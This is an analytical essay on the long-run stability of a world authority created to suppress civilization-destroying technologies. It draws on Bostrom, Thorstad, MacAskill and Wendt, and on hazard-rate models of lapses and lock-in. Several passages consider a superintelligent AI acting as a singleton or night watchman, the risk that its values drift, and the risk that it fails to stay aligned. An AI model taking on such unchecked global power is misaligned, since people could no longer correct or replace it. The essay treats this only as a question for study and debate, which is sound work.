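# The Long-Run Stability of a World Authority Created for Security

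## What a security singleton is and what stability would mean

The idea that humanity needs an authority above all states to survive its own weapons is about as old as the atomic bomb. After 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control of atomic energy. In a more demanding version that has appeared since, a single world authority suppresses every technology able to destroy civilization for as long as anyone could build it, which may mean centuries or millions of years. Whether an authority could do that depends on how long it lasts and how it changes in that time.

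The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, "singleton", which in mathematics means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses it for a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

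A singleton could be a world government, whether democratic or dictatorial, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom suggests it could also be a moral code whose followers favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, the holdouts gain by joining. If the code then spreads to everyone and prescribes enough to coordinate what society does, it amounts to a single agency with no government at the top. A singleton may also contain people with different goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might be barely noticeable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy. If he is right, the record of past empires and ministries is good evidence about some singletons but much weaker evidence about others.

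By definition, a security singleton can prevent any threat to its existence, so nobody can overthrow it while it has that ability. This does not guarantee long-run stability, because the agency may lose the ability or stop using it for the purpose its founders intended.

### The case from security

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom put dangerous arms races first among the problems that a world of many independent powers might never solve. He argued this more fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

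The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is the present one, states cannot police well enough to stop every individual or small group, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Either is well short of extinction, but 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population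 killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

Bostrom's example of a danger from individuals is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough, any inventive science student could destroy a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to do so and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. He also explains why teaching people to be kinder would not help much. Nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would need to ruin civilization, and reasonable guesses range over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people is a change of only about a third of one order of magnitude, so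 it might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

States could cause a catastrophe without anyone so unusual being involved. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the Cold War takes place with slightly different technology: missile submarines are easy to track, a nuclear blast destroys other warheads over a wider radius, and launches are very hard to detect. Neither side can then rely on being able to retaliate. The side that strikes first would destroy the other and survive relatively unscathed, so mutual fear could be enough to start the war.

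Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, censorship fails as soon as someone else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials are useless when the materials are as common as glass and batteries. This leaves two capacities, preventive policing and strong global governance. Preventive policing is the capacity to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a mass-destructive act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that films and records continuously while software looks for suspicious movements. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Strong global governance is the capacity to make states cooperate on the gravest matters even when they have strong incentives to defect.

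Some dangers call for both surveillance within states and an authority above them. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a state that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone, and somebody would have to overrule it.

None of this mentions a singleton, and the argument supports only fairly narrow powers: preventing great-power war, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, controlling the worst technologies and managing the worst tragedies of the commons. States could still disagree about everything else. Bostrom allows that a sufficiently dominant superpower would serve as well as a multilateral body. But an institution that can inspect every state and stop any of them from building a forbidden weapon can also stop a challenger from arming, which is most of what it needs to secure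 its own supremacy. A security singleton is a singleton set up to carry out these four tasks.

Thought experiments can show what a black ball would be like, but not how likely one is, so they don't settle whether the world needs a security singleton. Bostrom leaves the vulnerable world hypothesis open, though he says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which black balls are extremely unlikely ever to turn up, even if governance stays as weak as it is.

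Nielsen also gives a reason to distrust common sense here. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in inert oxide. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire would spread to all the connected sand. Inhabitants who didn't know the chemistry would have thought this absurd.

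In a later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. The great powers could not have ended humanity in 1900, but by 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

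### Why the protection must not lapse

An authority of this kind cannot permanently remove the danger by destroying weapon designs. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, even a civilization that had collapsed and forgotten how to make the weapon would rediscover the method once it resumed nuclear physics. The vulnerability ends only if someone develops an affordable defence or if technology regresses so far that nobody can make the weapon. If no defence is possible and technology does not regress, the world is permanently vulnerable, and the authority has to guard against the weapon permanently.

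A lapse is a period in which the singleton's control has failed and dangerous technologies are again unguarded. People could not count on restoring control in time. Bostrom thinks a full surveillance system would take many years to set up, while in a bad case a discovery might be misused within hours or days.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which the risk to humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. Staying low is an important part of the definition. Aird (2020) notes in *What is existential security?* that even a very small yearly risk practically guarantees an eventual catastrophe if it never falls.

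How long a security authority must last depends on how long the danger lasts, and current proposals differ enormously on this. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries, so an authority would be needed only for those centuries. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes an explicitly transitional artificial superintelligence (ASI). "Night watchman" is political theorists' term for a minimal state that only keeps the peace. The ASI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the rise of competing superintelligences that it could not trust, while people worked out what to do next. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

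At the other extreme, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a watchman in every settled star system. These watchmen might switch themselves off only once the galaxies had drifted out of causal contact, so that a disaster in one could no longer reach the others.

An authority that disappeared after a century might therefore count as a success for Neyman and as a disaster under the Forethought plan. Retirement is also risky, because the major powers could agree to dissolve the authority while the dangerous technology is still within reach, and its protection would then lapse by consensus.

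### Lasting, keeping the purpose, and being good to live under

Discussions of a "stable" world authority tend to conflate three questions: whether it stays in power, whether it keeps to the purpose its founders gave it, and whether it is good to live under. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

An authority fails to last if it collapses through revolt, coup or exhaustion, or if part of its domain secedes. On Bostrom's definition, one independent colony within reach ends the singleton, even if the government on Earth carries on. A single unpoliced territory may also be enough for a black-ball technology to cause a catastrophe.

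A decline in vigilance is harder to notice, because the authority continues to operate. Inspectors who have found nothing for two hundred years have little reason to look hard, and their budget is an obvious place to save money. Bostrom mentions bureaucratic sclerosis among the problems that a world government might be especially prone to because it is so far removed from the people it governs.

Capture occurs when a faction, leader or ideology takes over the authority and uses it for its own ends. Bostrom fears that this could end political progress, because the incumbents might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. A captured authority might still do its original job, since its new rulers have as much to fear from a homemade bomb as anyone. They may suppress dangerous technologies more zealously than the founders did, and suppress many other things as well.

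Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in the goals an institution or agent pursues, and it can happen without anyone seizing power. In human institutions, much of it comes from turnover, because officials die and their successors never hold quite the same values. But a single mind can drift too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) observe in *AGI and Lock-in* that people seem to store their values as a mass of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experience can change what they want, and that the same may be true of artificial minds. Deliberate revision, such as a world republic changing its policy after open debate, is not drift, though the two may be hard to tell apart from inside the institution.

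An authority can also fail without changing, by faithfully serving a mistaken goal. The Forethought proposal acknowledges that the watchmen's code may close off moral and social progress if it is too expansive and too hard to amend, but that rogue actors will find a way around it or rewrite it if it is too minimal or too easy to amend. Identical watchmen would also share any bug, while a variety of designs raises the chance that at least one of them is flawed. The code is even harder to get right because founders cannot list dangers that nobody has yet imagined, as Nielsen's magnesium planet illustrates. It therefore has to be amendable, but any amendment process could be captured.

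A singleton can be stable and still be terrible. A dictatorship that kept every black-ball technology out of circulation for a million years would have lasted and kept its purpose, but its subjects would have had no outside state to flee to or learn from. As Bostrom put it in 2005, "All the eggs are in one basket". A mild world federation that dissolved after eighty good years would have been benign but unstable, and it would leave "easy nukes" unguarded. The dictatorship does better purely as protection, so calling a singleton stable does not mean it is good. Nielsen would rather not depend on trusted governing authorities, because they are a single point of failure. He wants surveillance whose technical design protects the people under it, and concedes that nobody yet knows how to build it.

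### Lock-in and the prospect of permanence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They mean the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations. Under this definition, being 50 per cent confident that an institution is the kind that almost never falls is different from being certain that it is the kind that falls half the time. Stability can also be relative to particular threats. If one council has the sole right to change an institution's values, those values may be secure against every threat except the council itself.

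Lock-in, a broader notion, is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world is much smaller. Human extinction is one example. Another is colonists scattering in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently impossible, which would lock in the absence of a singleton. When the feature is the set of values that powerful actors might hold, the three authors call this global value lock-in. They do not treat it as bad in itself. Locking in poorly chosen values could be a permanent disaster, but liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

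William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that no sharp boundary separates lock-in from ordinary historical influence. Lock-in doesn't require that change be impossible, since the people in power might be able to alter the arrangement and simply never do so. It doesn't require the regime to survive, either. In MacAskill's example, whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the arrival of superintelligence could affect the far future however much the form of government later changed. A security singleton that lasted only fifty years could thus lock in a great deal, for instance by deciding who settles space, while one that held elections for a million years might lock in little beyond its own existence.

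In a 2005 note, Bostrom briefly suggests that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", which could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in ways that let it effectively prevent internal challenges. He gives no model or probability, and he adds that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised singletons harder to form. His condition is also almost entirely about staying in power. Watching the population does not address inspectors who have stopped looking, rulers whose aims have changed, or an error in the founding code. And if the authority lasts because of mind control, it does so by directly harming the people who live under it.

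## The arithmetic of lasting for a million years

Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might last forever is a claim about its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it fails, given that it has survived so far. If an authority has a chance r of failing in each century, its chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so even a very small risk per century adds up.

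| Hazard rate per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | about 2 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

An even chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard rate of about 0.007 per cent per century. A rate of 1 per cent per century implies an average life of 10,000 years, far longer than any state has lasted, but leaves practically no chance of reaching a million. A good early record would also be weak evidence of a low hazard rate. An authority with a 1 per cent rate has about a nine in ten chance of surviving its first thousand years, so the people under it could hardly distinguish it from one a thousand times safer.

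The philosopher David Thorstad thinks writers on existential risk often hide these demands by quoting the risk over the whole future instead of the risk per century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) discusses Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk has to be below two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century, about 100,000 times higher.

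Thorstad also treats low risk as a problem of coordination between generations. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per generation, a single generation that runs a risk of one in ten needs about 100,000 perfectly safe successors to make up for it. Nobody can punish a later generation for carelessness, and each generation has reasons to leave the sacrifices to others. A security singleton is one way to bind them. But if people run it, its officials also come in generations, so the same problem returns inside the institution.

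### What a lasting fall in risk is worth

In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), the same arithmetic applies to humanity as a whole. His target is the view that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value because the future could be so large. He starts from a Simple Model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, each carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

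V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If someone reduces this century's risk r by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, the value v of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. Multiplying the two gives fv. The r cancels because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also shortens the future they can expect if they survive. Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and neither can be worth more than one century of human life.

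Temporary protection does only a little better. If an authority removed all risk for N centuries and then vanished, it would add N centuries to the expected future. Even a permanent 90 per cent cut in risk, from 20 per cent per century to 2 per cent, would add only 45 centuries.

Thorstad finds one good way to rescue astronomical value, the time of perils hypothesis. In his model of it, the risk is r for the first N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, here written q:

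V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − q)/q.

This is a weighted average of the value of a permanently dangerous world and the value of a safe one, where (1 − r)^N is the chance of surviving the perilous period. If r is 20 per cent and the danger lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when q is 0.1 per cent, and 160 when q is 0.01 per cent. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century for either value of q, because humanity has only a one in 70,000 chance of surviving it. The argument for astronomical value therefore holds only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly permanent.

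Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today can arrange such safety. He grants that new international institutions might reduce risk for several centuries, but asks whether they will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". He fairly allows for descendants, since a chain of successors would do as well as one immortal organisation if no gap between them proved fatal. He doesn't prove that a permanent security singleton is impossible, but anyone defending one has to explain how it or its successors would last that long.

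### Reasons to expect such a fall

*High risk, low reward* examines three proposed causes of a lasting fall in risk, one of which is growing wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord has developed the idea by listing virtues a whole civilization might acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much or how it would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Merging the large nations into one actor, for example, would enlarge each one's constituency at most twentyfold, so it could make safety at most twenty times as important to them. This limits how much a united humanity would care about safety, but it is little guide to how well an authority with inspectors everywhere could police the danger, which is what Bostrom's case depends on. Thorstad's point about patience is a bigger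 problem for a democratic world authority, because voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The second proposal comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Society divides its labour between producing consumption goods, which raises risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Under certain conditions, a society that allocated its resources optimally would therefore move into safety work fast enough to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the gravest risks come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Real societies also underfund safety because every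 country would rather let others pay. A world authority with the power to tax could fix the underfunding, but it could not make safety research harmless.

Thorstad's third candidate is space settlement, which protects well against natural disasters. But Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonies on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence or a determined group with a pathogen, and settlements far enough apart to help are many millennia away.

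None of these is a security singleton. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks, because the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. His published case against the other explanations therefore leaves this one untested.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argues that extinction risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because well-designed AI would block dangerous AI and many other threats. David Bernard quotes this argument in a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Shulman adds that a chance above 50 per cent of reaching such a state would make the life expectancy of civilization very long. For example, a 50 per cent chance of surviving for a billion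 years adds half a billion years to that life expectancy.

Bernard breaks the AI version of the time of perils argument into 18 premises. Five of them concern the fall in risk: the AI must be able to handle the other existential risks, stop misaligned rivals, remain aligned indefinitely, stay out of the hands of bad actors, and not meet an unforeseen danger. He gives no probabilities, but he thinks low confidence in the whole argument is reasonable. For illustration, five independent premises would all hold 59 per cent of the time if each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, and 3 per cent of the time if each had a 50 per cent chance. The real premises are probably not independent, since an AI that can handle every other risk is also well placed to stop its rivals.

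The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied to Thorstad that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable, because even a 1 per cent chance of an enormously valuable future makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that the hypothesis combines four strong claims: risk is now startlingly high, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. There are countless competing stories about the far future, so most of them must have minute probabilities, and he thinks assigning this one a probability of 1 per cent requires an argument.

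Yetter-Chappell responded that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the published paper had only called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive". Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had gone further and called the hypothesis "probably false", but a claim that is probably false can still have much more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic but, as Thorstad points out, it can't show that the probability is 1 per cent. Even if that figure is correct and makes a permanent authority worth attempting, the attempt would have a 99 per cent chance of failing.

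### A guard that fails and comes back

The models so far assume that the level of risk changes at most once. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same family of models to more complicated patterns of risk. For a security singleton, the obvious complication is that it may collapse and someone may then rebuild it.

Suppose the singleton removes all risk while it stands but fails once every 250 years on average, which is roughly how long large states have tended to last. Suppose also that each lapse lasts 20 years on average before someone restores control, and that the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe during a lapse is 20 per cent per century, or about 0.22 per cent per year.

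A single lapse then has a 4.3 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe before anyone restores control. On average, catastrophe comes at about the twenty-third lapse. Each cycle of guard and lapse takes about 269 years, so civilization would survive for about 6,300 years on average, compared with about 450 without a guard. The guard makes expected survival 14 times longer, but the chance of reaching a million years is still only about 1 in 10^69. In the time of perils model, this guard would correspond to a later risk of about 1.6 per cent per century, which is far too high for the future to have astronomical value.

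Lengthening the guard's life and shortening the gaps help about equally at first. If the guard lasts 500 years on average, expected survival rises to about 12,200 years, and if the gaps average ten years instead of twenty, it rises to about 11,900. To reach an average of a million years, the guard would have to last about 43,000 years between failures or, if only the gaps were shortened, the world would have to restore control within about six weeks. Quick recovery sounds easier, which is a reason to keep a successor organisation ready, but an organisation that can take over the world's security within six weeks may be tempted to do so before the first one has failed.

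All the inputs are guesses. The 20 per cent figure is Thorstad's round number for a pessimist, and it covers every existential risk, including some that an authority might be unable to stop. It is too generous to assume no risk while the authority is in place, and probably too generous to assume a constant risk during lapses. After centuries of progress in neighbouring fields, a suppressed weapon might be far easier to build than when the authority banned it. An authority is also likely to collapse in wartime, when people have the most reason to use whatever weapons they can make. If a lapse were as likely to end in catastrophe as in restoration, and the other inputs were unchanged, civilization would last only about 520 years on average.

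### Lock-in escape velocity

An authority might also become harder to overthrow the longer it lasts. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of holding power for only 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Rulers of almost any kind have a motive to attempt it, because staying in power helps them protect whatever they value. They can also start without a method of holding power for ever, so the point of no return could come before such a method exists.

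The arithmetic is very different from that of a constant hazard rate. Terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on add up to more than a million years after only 17 terms. If the authority has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each term, its chance of surviving all 17 is about 42 per cent. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves with each term, its chance of surviving is about 90 per cent.

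The first version makes a very strong assumption, because doubling the length of each term at a fixed risk per term means that the authority keeps getting safer. The seventeenth term lasts about 655,000 years, so a 5 per cent chance of failure during it means a risk below 0.001 per cent per century. The yearly risk has fallen by a factor of about 65,000 since the first decade. No evidence shows that any institution has become safer on this scale.

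Only the second version, in which the risk halves each term, is strictly "escape velocity". An authority with a 5 per cent risk in every term will eventually fail, though it has about a 25 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves each term, the total of all future risks is finite, and the chance of survival stays at about 90 per cent however long the horizon. Most of the danger then comes early. Raising the first term's risk to 30 per cent, and still halving it each term, lowers the chance of survival to about 51 per cent. Both starting risks and the halving are guesses, and we could not get better numbers from any observed case.

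*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a benign version, in which a constitutional convention adopts a temporary world constitution for one year, then renegotiates it and uses each extension to think harder about what to do next. In a comment on the essay, Jacob Watts pointed out that the original story holds the rulers' motives constant, whereas people's motives change as they deliberate. He also noted that a series of ever longer constitutions is itself a gradual lock-in. A transitional authority such as Neyman's night watchman could become locked in the same way if each extension seemed safer than retiring it.

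Watts's first point matters for a security singleton, which has to keep its purpose as well as its power. Suppose that in each term there is also an independent 5 per cent chance that the authority abandons its original task. The chance that it is still in power and doing that task after 17 terms falls from 42 to about 17 per cent. In the remaining cases, it has either lost power or is using it for something else.

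### Not knowing the hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate of an institution that has never existed, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an authority has a hazard rate of 1 per cent per century, and a 10 per cent chance that the rate is 0.001 per cent. The weighted average is about 0.9 per cent, and an authority with exactly that rate would have about 5 chances in 10^40 of lasting a million years. But the observer should put the chance at about 9 per cent, because an authority with the lower rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long.

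Every century of survival is also evidence that the authority is durable. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to have longer futures ahead of them. He shows that the hazard rate need not fall with age, as people often think it must. The effect also arises when the rate is constant or rising, as long as there is a probability distribution over how large it is. Fragile things fail early, so the survivors are increasingly the ones that were robust all along.

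This learning can be very slow. In the example above, the observer's confidence that the authority was durable would rise only from 10 per cent to 11 after it had survived a thousand years. It would reach about 94 per cent after 50,000 years, much too late to help anyone decide whether to create the authority.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, applies similar reasoning to humanity's survival. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. It also discusses two economists' disagreement over the yearly risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both equally credible should give Ng's view much more weight when estimating the risk in the distant future, because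 humanity is more likely to survive until then if Ng is right.

How much weight the constant-rate calculations deserve therefore depends partly on how confident one is in the rate. A 10 per cent chance that a nearly indestructible kind of security singleton is possible and that its founders would build it is enough to give a security singleton a 9 per cent chance of lasting a million years. The 10 per cent figure is invented, however, and a real estimate would need support. The same uncertainty also raises the odds that a captured singleton would last, because the reasoning applies to any kind of authority.

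### Tyranny and extinction as competing end states

A final illustration treats permanent tyranny and extinction as two states that nobody can leave. Suppose that in each century extinction has a chance a of happening and tyranny a chance b, and that they cannot both happen in the same century. Then the probability that extinction comes first is a/(a + b), and the probability that tyranny does is b/(a + b). These odds depend only on the ratio of a to b, while the average wait, 1/(a + b) centuries, depends only on their sum.

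Suppose that a world without an authority has a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny in each century. On average, one of the two happens after about 480 years, and it is tyranny only about 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that an authority reduces the chance of extinction to 0.1 per cent but doubles the chance of tyranny to 2 per cent. The average wait grows to about 4,800 years, but the outcome is tyranny about 95 per cent of the time. Even if the authority left the chance of tyranny at 1 per cent, the outcome would be tyranny about 91 per cent of the time, because extinction would be much less likely to happen first.

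All of these rates are guesses, and published estimates of the risk of tyranny vary widely. The model also assumes that a tyranny can be permanent, which is true only if something like lock-in escape velocity is possible. If tyrannies collapse as other regimes do, the lapse model applies to them instead, and the danger comes from what happens when they fall.

Now suppose that in each century there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone develops reliable defences against the dangerous technologies, after which the world is safe without an authority. If there is no authority in the meantime, the outcome is extinction 77 per cent of the time, tyranny 4 per cent and safety 19 per cent. With an authority, the figures are about 1, 28 and 70 per cent. In this case a temporary authority does a great deal of good, even at twice the risk of tyranny per century. But the people who run it may have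 little desire to find a defence that makes them unnecessary. If their control of research cut the chance of finding one to 0.5 per cent per century, the world would reach safety 19 per cent of the time, the same as with no authority, and most of the remaining cases would be tyrannies.

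## Political theory on a world state without rivals

No world state has ever existed, so nobody can measure how often one fails. Political theorists instead ask why ordinary states collapse or reform, and which of those causes would remain if there were only one state. Their answers differ widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in 1756 that a proposed federation of European princes would last forever if it existed for one day, because its members would see how much they gained from it, but he doubted that anything short of a revolution could create it. Immanuel Kant feared that a single power ruling the world would become a despotism and then collapse.

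### Wendt and the struggle for recognition

The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt makes the most ambitious argument for stability in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, and guesses that one will form within 100 to 200 years. It would not need a single army, a single leader or any say over culture and local politics. A completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. As evidence of a trend toward consolidation, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today.

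Weapons are part of Wendt's explanation of how a world state would form. States that fear one another compete to build better weapons, so war becomes more destructive, until no state can protect its people by itself. But Wendt doesn't think fear is enough. Nuclear powers can deter each other, and may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. And states that trust each other too little to disarm probably also trust each other too little to set up the authority that would make disarming safe.

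Wendt therefore adds a motive from the philosopher Hegel. People want recognition, meaning that others accept them as subjects with rights and don't feel free to kill or use them. They want it both as individuals and as members of a group, and some will die for it. Wendt argues that one-sided recognition cannot last, because people who lack it resist, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. One-sided recognition also fails to satisfy the master in Hegel's example of a master and a slave, because he doesn't value respect from someone he considers worthless.

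Wendt uses this motive to explain why each arrangement short of a world state gives way to another. In a bare system of states, each state treats the others as enemies. One state may conquer the rest, but it then faces revolts by peoples it does not recognize. If the states are evenly matched, they wear each other out and agree to respect each other's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, which creates a society of states. Limited wars over territory are still legitimate in such a society, but people have less reason to accept dying in them once nobody threatens their nation's existence. If they push their governments into renouncing war, the result is a world society, whose members settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help one another. A revolution could still turn one member into an aggressor, so the others have reason to form a collective security system, in which they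 treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

Kant's own scheme stops at about this point. Wendt goes further because the members of a collective security system are still sovereign, and any of them may leave, rearm and reclaim the right to kill foreigners. He regards recognition that depends on the goodwill of the strong as charity, and expects weaker states and individuals to keep demanding an enforceable right. As destructive weapons spread, the great powers will find those demands harder to ignore. The process ends when states transfer authority over organized violence to a world state.

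Wendt then asks whether anything inside a world state would make it collapse. He argues that a state formed through mutual recognition is unlikely to become despotic, while one that withheld recognition would be an empire and so unstable. Nationalism broke up the old empires because they refused to recognize their subjects, and a world state that recognizes nations would remove that grievance. Groups also usually define themselves by contrast with outsiders, which a world state would not have. Wendt suggests that it could define itself against its own violent past, much as modern Germany defines itself against the Nazi state.

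### How long the long run is

Wendt argues that the international system tends towards a world state, but a security singleton must also last without lapses. He calls the world state an "attractor", a condition towards which a system tends and to which it returns after a disturbance. He concedes that outside shocks could bring it down, and says only that any step backwards will eventually be reversed. The world state could therefore collapse and re-form many times without contradicting his theory, and each lapse would carry a risk of catastrophe. Wendt compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which inevitably becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A black-ball technology is an interruption of that kind, and his theory gives no reason to think that civilization would survive to rebuild.

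Mutual recognition also does little to prevent violence by individuals. Wendt expects violence against a world state to count as crime, which he thinks is no stable alternative to the state. That is probably true of ordinary crime, but someone with an "easy nuke" could destroy a city without offering an alternative political order.

The argument is weakest in claiming that a world empire would be unstable. Wendt says that conquered peoples will eventually try to break away, but they might try and fail. He lists reasons why unequal societies have survived for long periods: people often put their safety first, they may come to believe that they deserve no better, would-be rebels struggle to coordinate, and the state punishes those who try. A singleton with good surveillance could strengthen several of these. He also counts the power to prevent secession as a source of stability for a world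 state, and an empire would have that power too. His theory only requires oppression to fail "in the long run", and he never says how long that is. If it means ten thousand years, a despotic world state could last for hundreds of generations and still count as unstable in Wendt's sense.

A further difficulty is who would protect citizens from the world state. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) follows the legal theorist Carl Schmitt in placing sovereignty with whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer, including who counts as an enemy. About 190 states have that power now. A world state would take it over, and its citizens' recognition would then depend on the goodwill of whoever held it, the same fault Wendt finds in collective security. Courts, elections and divided powers might restrain the holder, as they do in some states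 today, so the objection isn't fatal. But the stability would then come from the design of those institutions, which he says little about in his theory.

Wendt also changes his argument in the 2015 talk by treating the moral case for a world state as essential to explaining why it will arise. He expects liberal democracy to spread, and thinks its citizens will find it increasingly hard to reconcile equal rights with a system in which each state may kill foreigners without answering to them. But if liberal values help create the world state, it may also need them to survive, and value drift over centuries could lead people to stop holding them. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the claim of inevitability on similar grounds, arguing that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. This implies that people could also choose to dismantle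 a world state.

### Whether a world system would last or only arise

Jebari and Adler (2025) connect this literature to extinction risk in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. Thorstad had complained that defenders of the time of perils hypothesis give no good reason to expect a permanent fall in risk. Jebari and Adler answer that several well-known theories of international relations predict one. They define a world system of governance as global institutions that make war between states much rarer, have legitimate authority to settle disputes and make cooperation much easier. It could range from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state, and they don't commit to any version.

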